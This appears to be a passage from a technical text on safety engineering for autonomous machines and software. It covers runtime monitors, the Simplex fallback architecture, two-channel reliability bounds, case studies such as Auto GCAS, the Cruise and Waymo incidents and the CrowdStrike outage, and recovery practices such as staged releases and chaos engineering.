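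People cope badly with alarms that are nearly always false. If each car makes one decision a second, a supervisor watching 20 cars would get an alarm every 50 seconds but a real one about every 84 minutes. After dozens of false alarms, the supervisor would reasonably expect the next one to be false too, and could easily dismiss a real one. Yet in the survey of practitioners, notifying a human operator was the most common response to a violation, at 30%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that human intervention gives limited protection if operators lack the time, information or authority to act.

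A second monitor can filter the alarms before they reach a person. If it confirms 99% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, the original 10,100 alarms are reduced to about 98 real and 100 false ones. This works only if the two monitors' errors are independent. Two monitors that use the same camera may both raise a false alarm at the same glare, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

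### Slower recovery as an early warning

All these monitors need a rule, an expected range or examples to compare with. *Critical slowing down* offers a more general warning. A healthy drone levels off quickly after a small gust, but it takes longer to recover as its control system gets closer to instability, even while it appears to fly normally.

In the simplest model, a fraction *a* of each disturbance remains after one time step, so x(t+1) = a·x(t) + new disturbances. If *a* is 0.5, 12.5% of a disturbance remains after three steps. If *a* is 0.9, 73% remains, and if *a* is 1, the disturbance never dies away. In this model, *a* equals the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. After removing slow trends, an engineer can calculate this from ordinary sensor data without a model of the machine.

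van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, tested the idea on a simulated pendulum that a moving cart had to keep upright. They strengthened the pendulum's tendency to fall in steps and ran 100 simulations at each step. When they doubled it from its normal strength, the median autocorrelation rose from 0.74 to 0.79, and at two and a half times it reached 0.83. At three times, the pendulum fell in 98% of the runs. The average error in its angle gave less warning, since it was no larger at double strength than at half strength.

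The researchers then cut pieces off one propeller of a real four-rotor drone, reducing that rotor's thrust by 14.6% or 21.5%. At each damage level, they flew the drone five times in a hover and five times in a figure of eight. With the greater damage, the drone could hover, but three of the five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash, and in the other two it repeatedly climbed out of control. Its autocorrelation was already clearly higher during hovering. With the lesser damage, autocorrelation looked normal during hovering and rose only in the harder figure-of-eight flights. The indicator therefore describes stability under current conditions and may miss a weakness that appears only under greater demands. The study calls this property "resilience", but it is closer to robustness.

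The indicator is also noisy. An earlier study of 247 flights, *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026), compared typical values from healthy and damaged drones. A drone with 10% propeller damage had a higher value than a healthy one with probability 0.59, where 0.5 would mean no difference. At 15% damage the probability was 0.76. Wind could look like moderate damage. The method also needs healthy flights for comparison, and it does not show how close the drone is to losing control.

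van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, turned the signal into an alarm. Slowing alone produced too many false alarms, so they also used Bayesian inference to compare recent readings with normal flight and with the pattern expected near instability. On recorded flights of four drones, the method correctly detected 90 of 91 losses of control. For one drone, the warning came 0.44 seconds ahead on average, which is long enough for a flight computer but not for a person. It worked almost as well when the researchers assumed what readings near instability would look like instead of using examples, a real advantage because failures are rare and dangerous to collect. But it also raised alarms on 5 of 31 normal flights. If one flight in 1,000 lost control, that rate would mean about 160 false alarms for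 each real one.

### What nobody thought to measure

In the drone studies, the autocorrelation indicator picked up signs of a weak motor, although nobody had designed it to find one and it needed no information about the cause. This partly answers the main objection to monitoring, which is that a monitor can detect only what somebody thought to measure. In the 247 flights, damage to the left rotors raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the right ones, probably because the motors and propellers were of uneven quality. The rear left motor ran 5°C warmer than the others.

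A person still had to choose rotor speed as the signal, and the researchers say that finding a suitable signal for other systems remains an open problem. The method gives no warning of a collision or a part that breaks suddenly. It also measures recovery from small disturbances, which may be a poor guide to recovery from large ones. In the retry-storm example, a server that handles 1,000 requests a second clears a backlog of 1,000 in 1.25 seconds when 200 new requests arrive each second, and in 1.43 seconds when 300 do. Recovery is only slightly slower at the higher rate, but a large enough surge can then trap the server in overload, which cannot happen at 200.

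A system can also be stable while doing the wrong thing. The Waymo cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix were presumably steering and braking normally, so monitoring for slower recovery would not have revealed the mistake. A monitor for closed ramps might have, if somebody had thought to add one and the cars could recognise the signs. Hazard analysis can suggest more assumptions to monitor, but only those that the analysts think of. Sometimes outsiders notice a problem first. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers had trouble with Waymo's hotline six months before the blackout, a problem that no monitor inside a car could have detected.

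## Fallback designs: switching to something simpler

Engineers often give a system a *fallback*, a simpler or more conservative mode to switch to when a monitor signals that the normal mode is no longer trustworthy. They may be able to check the fallback thoroughly even if the normal mode is too complex to verify. The fallback works only if the system switches to it early enough and in a place where it is safe.

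### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the best-known design of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*, in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The design switches between a subsystem built for performance and one built for high assurance, according to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised.

Sha explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one but allow it only to rearrange the items. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the order is wrong or the answer is late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program contains mistakes.

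A car's software cannot check a steering command this way, because there is no simple test of whether the command is right. A Simplex car uses a weaker check. Its high-performance controller proposes commands, and a *decision module* chooses between that controller and a simple, verified one. The module allows even a doubtful command as long as the simple controller could still keep the car safe afterwards.

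Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for over 25 years. Under Sha's rule, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The untrusted controller can also be a person. A hospital patient may press the button for more morphine too often, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

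A fault in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part or stop it from running on time in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design guards only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on the same operating system and it crashes, the car loses its fallback too. Purdue University's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, therefore recommends a "no-frills" operating system for the simple part. Sha also suggests building that part directly into hardware.

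### Working out when to switch

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet broken the rule "do not touch the wall", but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore needs a rule that makes it switch while the simple controller can still stop the car.

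*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety constraint. The *recoverable set* contains the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system in that set forever. The car near the wall is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state consists of its speed *v* and the clear distance ahead *d*. Suppose the simple controller does nothing but brake. The brakes take a time *t* to respond, during which the car covers *vt* metres, and then they slow it at a rate *b*, which takes another *v*²/2*b* metres. The recoverable set is therefore every state in which

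d ≥ vt + v²/2b

At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and another 400/10 = 40 metres while braking. It must therefore switch while at least 50 metres of road ahead are clear.

A real decision module needs slightly more distance because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second, the complex controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check. The car would then be two metres closer and moving at 20.3 m/s, and it would need 51.4 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch at about 53.4 metres.

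The answer also depends heavily on the road surface:

| Speed | Clear distance needed at 5 m/s² | At 2.5 m/s² (slippery road) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 195 m |

If the car switches at 50 metres but can brake at only 2.5 m/s² because the road is slippery, it hits the obstacle at 14 metres a second, or about 51 km/h. The proof that the fallback is safe is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false. Engineers could assume a slippery road all the time, but the car would then brake on dry roads for obstacles that its normal controller was about to avoid.

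The recoverable set is much harder to calculate for an aircraft or a robot arm with many variables, so engineers often settle for a smaller set that they can prove safe, which causes unnecessary switches. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some newer designs do part of the calculation during operation. Some of these use a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation takes too long.

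The decision module also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control as soon as the car had slowed slightly, the complex controller might speed up and cross the limit again, making the car lurch as control switched back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) avoids this with a *dwell time*, a minimum period under the simple controller that is long enough for the vehicle to stabilise.

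### Saving pilots from the ground

Simplex is one of a family of designs that aviation engineers call *runtime assurance*, which place a safety mechanism between an unverified controller and the machine. Some, like Simplex, replace the controller's command entirely, while others change it only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues see these designs as practical for software that changes often, because the safety mechanism does not depend on how the main controller works and need not be verified again when engineers update that controller. They add that the mechanism should increase confidence in a reasonably good controller and should not be used to justify a bad one.

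The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter aircraft has the best record of any design in this family. Its untrusted controller is the pilot. According to Air Force Research Laboratory staff, who developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map, takes over at the last instant, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

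In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. If the tests were representative, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in about 560 activations. By May 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved four pilots. According to Defence Blog, Lockheed Martin counted ten pilots and nine F-16s saved by May 2020. Nobody can prove that all of these aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt in cases where the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

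The potential benefit of Auto GCAS is large because flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Because the system waits until the last instant, it doesn't interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. Avoiding interference is harder in civil flying, where every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground. A version for light aircraft provided protection in 98.5% of test cases. But in recorded data from more than 8,000 ordinary flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of them, especially near airports, so pilots would probably switch it off.

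Auto GCAS also handles an unusually easy problem. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and a working fighter can nearly always escape by climbing. A car must avoid people who may step out from behind a van, and it has no escape route as dependable as climbing.

### Doer, checker and fallback

Designers of automated driving often divide the work among three channels. The *doer* plans a path using all the car's software, including the learned parts. The *checker* tests whether that path is safe, for instance by applying the stopping-distance rule. If the checker rejects the path, the car follows one from the *fallback* channel, which only plans how to stop the car in a sensible place.

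A checker alone would not be enough, because rejecting a bad path leaves a moving car with no path. The fallback channel therefore has to keep a fresh plan ready. It also needs its own computer, power supply and, ideally, sensors, or a fault that disables the doer may disable the fallback too.

The checker should test what matters for safety, even if the doer's specification is about something else. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) illustrates this with an Airbus A340 that lost two of its four engines over Europe in February 2005. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but the computer that moved it between tanks could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level in the tanks that fed the engines, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid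 false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Two separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid this problem in systems where one channel is very simple.

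Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody would claim that it contains no faults. Its second channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that it is *perfect*, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail. Either channel can shut down the reactor. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument has four steps:

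1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand *and* B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about B, which does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing it says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

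If p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, the system's failure probability is at most p_A × p_B. With p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. Testing can support the figure for A, but the figure for B has to come from its simplicity, from proofs, and from a testing record without failures, since a single failure would show that B is imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

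The bound assumes that p_A and p_B are known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and the same doubt may affect both estimates. Suppose the assessor is unsure whether the engineers understood the requirements. If they did, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If they did not, both are nine times higher. When the two cases are equally likely, the averages are 0.001 and 0.01, whose product is one in 100,000. But the average of the two products is 1.64 in 100,000, so multiplying the averages is too optimistic.

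Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for anything that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. The bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which raises the result in the Sizewell-style example to two in 100,000. C also limits how low a bound anyone can claim. Even if p_A and p_B were both one in 10,000, making their product one in 100 million, the total would still be about one in 100,000.

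Littlewood and Povyakalo offer an alternative, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for p_B, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This method does not assume that the two estimates are independent, but a 15% doubt is large for a safety-critical system.

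The same reasoning applies to missed deadlines. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood pair a full-featured channel with one that runs only the critical code. Engineers have measured the full channel's running times and calculated the worst-case times of the simpler one. If the full channel misses one deadline in 1,000 hours and there is a one in 100 chance that the calculation is wrong, both channels will miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours on average.

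Driverless cars fit the argument less well. Suppose the doer makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the checker has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one undetected mistake in 10 million hours. But if the doer and checker share cameras, and glare hides an obstacle from both once in a million hours, glare causes ten times as many failures as everything else. A checker that must recognise pedestrians also depends on machine learning, which nobody can plausibly call perfect. The argument is strongest for cars when the checker can use a different kind of sensor, such as radar, and has a simple check to perform.

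### Fallbacks in simulated traffic

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a fallback for driving programs that use a single learned model to turn camera images into a planned path. Their system, ARGUS, predicts how the car and everything around it will move over the next three seconds. If it repeatedly predicts a collision or a missed stop signal, or if the car is stuck, a rule-based driving program takes over. Control returns to the model only after an unbroken run of safe predictions.

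They added ARGUS to three driving models in a simulator full of staged hazards. On 220 short routes, the share that each model completed in time and without a violation rose considerably:

| Driving model | Alone | With ARGUS | With ARGUS and perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |

In the last column, the simulator gave ARGUS the exact position of everything, so the gap between the last two columns shows how much imperfect perception worsened the results. Across all the tests, ARGUS took over before 94% of violations but prevented only 64%, which suggests that taking over often did not help, perhaps because the car was already outside the recoverable set. About 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary.

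These improvements are large, but the models still drove very poorly. With ARGUS, UniAD's collisions on the short routes fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre, and none of the models completed any of 20 longer routes, with or without ARGUS. The rule-based driver's settings also include a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road. Assessing each camera frame took 365 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres a second travels more than seven metres. The results support the principle of a fallback, but a real car would need a faster monitor and more realistic braking settings.

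A fallback that prevents collisions can still let a journey fail. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions that were harmless at the time but would make it miss a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel. A Simplex-style safety system detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still possible raised this to 73%.

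The car completed more missions when the monitor looked further ahead, even though the monitor intervened less often. When it looked one step ahead, it triggered the fallback about 17 times per drive and the car completed 52% of its missions. When it looked four steps ahead, it triggered the fallback about five times per drive and the car completed 72%. The one-step monitor often detected problems too late to fix them.

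The fallback came on in all 30 drives that still failed, and 24 of those drives included a failure of basic driving safety. The fallback could only slow the car and keep it in a lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. In both simulations, better detection would have solved only part of the problem, because the car also needed a fallback that could get it out of danger.

### When stopping or pulling over does harm

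When a car cannot complete its trip, it seeks a stable state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Some risk remains in that state, and the best choice of state depends on where the car is and what still works.

| Fallback | What must still work | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | On a motorway, or in the path of an ambulance |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering and a view of the roadside | Someone is beside or beneath the car |
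| Drive slowly to a safer place | Nearly everything | The fault affects something the car needs to get there |

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the danger of choosing the wrong fallback. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice and the engineering investigation it commissioned, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so the car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

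The car was in the safest state available when it first stopped. Its fallback then took it out of that state because the software had not detected the person under the car. In Simplex terms, the designers had treated pulling over as safe from any state that followed a side impact, and the software's estimate of the car's state was wrong. A human driver who had felt such a collision would probably have got out to look.

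Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after this kind of crash. Staying put is clearly right when someone is under the car, but it also makes cars more likely to block streets and fire engines. City officials had already complained about stationary robotaxis doing this, which is one reason to program cars to pull over. No single response is safe in both situations, so a safe fallback also requires cars to get better at detecting people close to or under them.

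The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 shows how a fallback that is reasonable for one car can fail for a fleet. If one Waymo car waits at a dark traffic light for a person's confirmation, other traffic can drive around it, but hundreds of waiting cars block the streets. Even years of testing a single car's response might not reveal this problem.

If each of 800 cars independently spends one minute in every 1,000 waiting for help, on average fewer than one is waiting at any given time. But during a power cut, hundreds of them may stop at once for the same reason.

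The fleet therefore needs its own recoverable set. Suppose emergency vehicles can no longer get through a city's streets once more than 400 cars are stationary. During a power cut, ten more cars get stuck every minute, and the operator needs 30 minutes to take the rest off the road. Another 300 cars will get stuck in that time, so the operator has to suspend the service before more than 100 are stationary. This is the stopping-distance rule again, with the operator's response time in place of the brakes'. Waymo suspended its service hours into the emergency, which was far too late by any such rule.

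Stopping was also a poor fallback for the empty Waymo car that stood in floodwater in Atlanta in May 2026. If it had carried passengers and the water had kept rising, staying put could have been the worst thing to do.

### When there is no safe state

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop as a car can. The fallback for Ariane 5's inertial units was to shut down, which makes sense for faulty equipment on the ground, but the rocket could not fly without them.

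A monitor can also cause harm in flight by reacting to a real condition that its designers thought impossible. Littlewood and Rushby describe a case from May 1997, when the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft actually rolled that fast, the monitor reset a data connection as if it had failed, and the pilots' main displays went blank during the attempted recovery. The monitor had followed its specification, so proving it correct would not have helped.

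The two-channel bound for a reactor relies on either channel being able to make the reactor safe by shutting it down. In an aircraft, when a monitor switches off a faulty unit, the wrong output stops but another unit has to take over the work. Littlewood and Rushby therefore account for needless shutdowns separately. If a false alarm only prompts pilots to go through a checklist, modest confidence in the monitor is enough. If it blanks the displays, they suggest that the chance that the monitor is imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as one in a million.

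Some aircraft fallbacks have to finish the flight. Garmin's Autoland takes over when the pilot cannot fly and lands the aircraft at an airport. It was first used in service on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver, the aviation magazine AIN (2026) reports. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still conscious, but chose to leave the system in control. One landing is too few to estimate a failure rate. In 2025 Autoland also became available on the piston-engined Cirrus SR20 and SR22, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026). Previously, only turboprops and jets costing several million dollars had carried it, so evidence may now accumulate faster.

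Autoland is much more complicated than a controller that only brakes, so engineers would find it harder to argue that it is perfect. A backup that must keep the vehicle going loses some of the simplicity that makes Simplex attractive. Ships without crews have a similar difficulty, because there may be nobody on board to notice or repair a fault. Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, suggest backups that do the same essential job in a more robust but less efficient way. A ship that can steer and move slowly on its backup may take days longer to arrive, but it can still avoid other ships.

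## Adaptation and recovery during operation

A system running on a fallback still needs repair. *Adaptation* changes how a system works so that it can keep meeting its goals, and *recovery* restores the service it has lost. Both differ from a fallback, which engineers prepare in advance. If a warehouse robot's wheel motor weakens, parking at the side of the aisle is a fallback, driving on more slowly is an adaptation, and replacing the motor is recovery.

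The three overlap, since an adaptation that engineers fully planned in advance is hardly different from a fallback. In *From Chance to Choice*, a thesis on software-controlled machines, Caldas (2024) uses "resilience" more broadly than Woods does, to cover avoiding, withstanding, recovering from and adapting to trouble. Caldas argues that software has to decide some of this while it runs, because unexpected effects may appear only then.

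### One robot's loop

Most self-adaptive software follows a loop that IBM described in the early 2000s. The steps in the loop share stored knowledge, such as a map and a model of the machine. Suppose the warehouse robot has 12 minutes to carry an order 480 metres. At its normal speed of 1 metre a second, the trip takes 8 minutes.

1. **Monitor.** The software reads the wheel speeds and finds that the left wheel no longer exceeds 0.8 metres a second.
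2. **Analyse.** It compares this with its model of the robot. At full speed the right wheel would outrun the left one and the robot would veer into the shelves, so it cannot carry on as before.
3. **Plan.** Limiting both wheels to 0.8 metres a second would make the trip last 10 minutes. Handing the order to another robot would take 11 and tie up two machines. The software picks the lower speed.
4. **Execute.** It changes the speed limit and corrects its model of the left wheel.

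The loop then starts again. If the wheel weakened further, to 0.6 metres a second, a full trip would take more than 13 minutes, and the software would hand over the next order instead.

The loop is a controller with a process model, so it can go wrong in the ways Leveson describes. If the speed sensor is faulty but the motor is sound, the robot slows down unnecessarily. The planner can choose only among the actions its designers gave it, so sustained adaptability, which means adapting for years, still depends on people who redesign the loop.

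### Giving up the lesser guarantee

Engineers can use a tool to build a controller directly from a formal specification. The specification lists *assumptions* about the environment and *guarantees* about the controller's behaviour, and the guarantees hold as long as the assumptions do. Once an assumption fails, the controller may do anything without violating its specification.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a way to repair the specification after such a failure. Its example is an arbiter, which controls access to a connection that two devices on a chip share. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while the connection is locked. No arbiter can do all this if the connection stays locked forever. The original specification avoids the problem by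 assuming that the connection is never locked, which is written G unlocked in the notation of the school bus rule.

Then a lock occurs. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the guarantee that nothing gets access during a lock, so the new arbiter ignored locks. Georgescu and colleagues show that it is enough to weaken the assumption to G F unlocked, which means that the connection always becomes available again at some point. The arbiter can then wait and still meet every guarantee. Their method learns possible repairs from the recorded violation and prefers those that stay close to the original specification. In five case studies, it found repairs that kept all the original guarantees, and it did better than deleting whatever no longer worked.

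A system sometimes has to relax a guarantee because an assumption behind it has failed. Suppose a warehouse robot must never enter an aisle with a person in it and must deliver every order within 12 minutes, on the assumption that the lift works. If the lift breaks down and the only other route takes 20 minutes, no controller can meet the deadline. The designers would want to extend the deadline to 25 minutes and keep the rule about people unchanged. Software can make that choice only if someone has specified which guarantee matters more.

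The method needs a recorded violation, so it cannot help with the first one. The weaker assumption is also harder to monitor, because "every lock eventually ends" sets no deadline and so no finite record can disprove it.

### Deciding whether damage is tolerable

Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, tested software that decides whether a robot under cyberattack should carry on, repair itself or stop. They simulated a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. At every step the software made up to three checks:

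- *Disruption* is tolerable if no compromised device is essential to the current task.
- *Degradation* is tolerable if a performance score stays above a threshold. The score is e^(−(*an* + *bm*)), where *n* is the number of compromised essential devices, *m* is the number of other compromised devices, and *a* and *b* are penalties that the researchers chose.
- *Mitigation* is feasible if repairing some of the devices would make both disruption and degradation tolerable.

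The robot carries on if the first two checks succeed. If either fails, it looks for a repair, and it halts if there is none. Five of the eight scenarios show how this works:

| Devices attacked | Score | Threshold | Repair available? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms, low penalty | Above 0.9 | 0.72 | No | Finished |
| Both arms, higher penalty | 0.67 | 0.72 | No | Halted |
| Both arms, higher penalty | 0.67, then about 0.8 | 0.72 | Yes | Finished |
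| Left wheels (essential) | 0.86 | 0.80 | No | Halted |
| Left wheels and left arm | 0.70 before repair | 0.80 | Yes, for the wheels | Finished 1.8 seconds late |

The software mostly behaved as its definitions required, although the paper's table lists one scenario as halted and its text says it was completed. It is less clear that the definitions are good. In the first two rows, the robot only had to drive somewhere, which did not require its arms. It finished in one case but halted in the other because the researchers had raised the penalty for losing an arm.

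Imrell and colleagues also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. They used no physical robot, they set the detector to register every attack, and every repair worked. A real detector would miss some attacks, and the robot would then keep using a compromised wheel that it treated as sound. The software looks for a repair by trying combinations of the compromised devices it can repair. Six such devices have 64 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so a larger machine would need a faster search.

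### Designing for recovery

Engineers can make recovery easier before anything fails. *Isolation* keeps one failed part from disabling the others. For example, a robot's navigation and arm control can run on separate computers. A *restart* clears corrupted memory and other temporary errors, but it doesn't fix a solid fault like Ariane 5's, which recurs under the same conditions.

*Rollback* returns a system to the last version that worked. Many devices that receive updates over the air keep two copies of their software for this purpose. The update replaces the idle copy, and the device restarts from the updated copy. If the new version does not confirm that it is working within a set time, the device goes back to the old copy. Rollback does not undo what the faulty version did in the meantime, such as saving data in a form that the old version cannot read.

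In a *staged release*, the maker sends an update to a small share of devices, watches them for a while, and then sends it to more. This works well for faults that appear quickly. Suppose a company has 4,000 cars that run day and night, and an update contains a fault that appears once in 100,000 hours of driving. Trying the update on 40 cars for a day gives 960 hours of driving and about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Once all the cars have the update, the fault will appear about once a day. A longer trial would be more likely to reveal the fault, but if the update closes a security hole, the other cars remain exposed while they wait.

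### The CrowdStrike update

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began with a small, ordinary defect. The company's security program, which it calls a sensor, runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives files describing new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the sensor expected 20 input fields, but the file of 19 July supplied 21. The sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of the memory set aside for the fields, and Windows crashed. The new file built on a capability introduced in February, and earlier files of this type had worked as expected.

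A test that compared the two numbers would have found the mismatch, so this was a removable defect. The harm was so widespread because CrowdStrike sent the file to its customers all at once. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the affected computers went into reboot loops, repeatedly starting up and crashing. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited an hour, it would have seen about 85,000 failures and could have stopped the release. It has since begun to release such files in stages.

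CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But computers that crashed during start-up often could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Someone then had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand, which also required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Automatically restoring the previous file after two or three failed starts would have avoided much of this work.

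CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the Windows sensors online before the update were back online by 24 July. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) puts the figure at about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the crash, and notes that the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Both percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the affected customers recovered.

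The encrypted disks illustrate a conflict that the software engineer Ian Sommerville had pointed out in his slides *Designing for recovery*. He observes that security depends on mistrusting people and restricting what they can reach, while recovery depends on trusting them with unusual powers. He suggests an emergency mode in which a system stops enforcing its rules and instead records what people do, so that investigators can check afterwards. This might suit a hospital's records, but an attacker could try to trigger the emergency mode.

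Sommerville measures a failure by the extra work it causes people, and wants designers to keep that work small. He describes a hospital system that sometimes reported fewer free beds than there were. None of its users considered this a failure, because they usually needed to know only whether they could admit a patient, and when the hospital was nearly full they had other ways to find out. A design that removed those other ways would have made the same error much more harmful.

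### Breaking things on purpose

Operators often discover a gap in their recovery procedures only when they need them, as AWS did in October 2025. *Chaos engineering* is the practice of deliberately causing faults in a live system to find such gaps earlier. Netflix made it well known in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond.

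In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos start each second, and predict that a certain fault will not change it. They cause the fault for a small share of users, compare them with an untouched group, and stop at once if the measure falls. The comparison group makes the result good evidence about that fault on that day.

The evidence that chaos engineering prevents outages is weaker. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of its machines to fix a security flaw. Netflix reported that the restarts affected 218 of its more than 2,700 database machines, that 22 of these did not come back, and that the service had no downtime. The company credited its practice with Chaos Monkey, a tool that shuts down machines at random. But it had also built spare copies and automatic replacement into its databases, and these might have prevented downtime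 without the experiments. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of chaos engineering across similar companies.

An experiment run at the wrong time can also make a system seem safer than it is. Engineers who tested the server in the retry-storm example on a quiet night, at 200 requests a second, would conclude that it was safe, but at its normal load of 600 a surge can keep it overloaded even after the surge has passed.

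The method transfers poorly to machines that can kill people. If an experiment interrupts a video, engineers can end it within seconds and the viewer can press play again, but a car crash that injures someone can't be undone. Suppose a robotaxi company switched off the front camera on 8 of its 800 cars once a week, and one test in 1,000 killed a person. The company would run 416 tests a year and cause a death roughly every two and a half years, and the people on the street would not have agreed to take part.

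Engineers can cause the same faults in a simulator or on a closed track, or run new software in a car without letting it control the car. These methods are much safer, but they lose the main advantage of chaos engineering, which is that the live system includes interactions nobody thought to model. The joint exercises that San Francisco wants from robotaxi companies would recover some of that advantage, since they would test real staff and telephone lines without endangering anyone in traffic.

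### When two loops fight each other

A serious objection to adaptation is that the feedback loops it adds can create new emergent behaviour. Two loops that each stabilise their own part of a system may together make the whole unstable.

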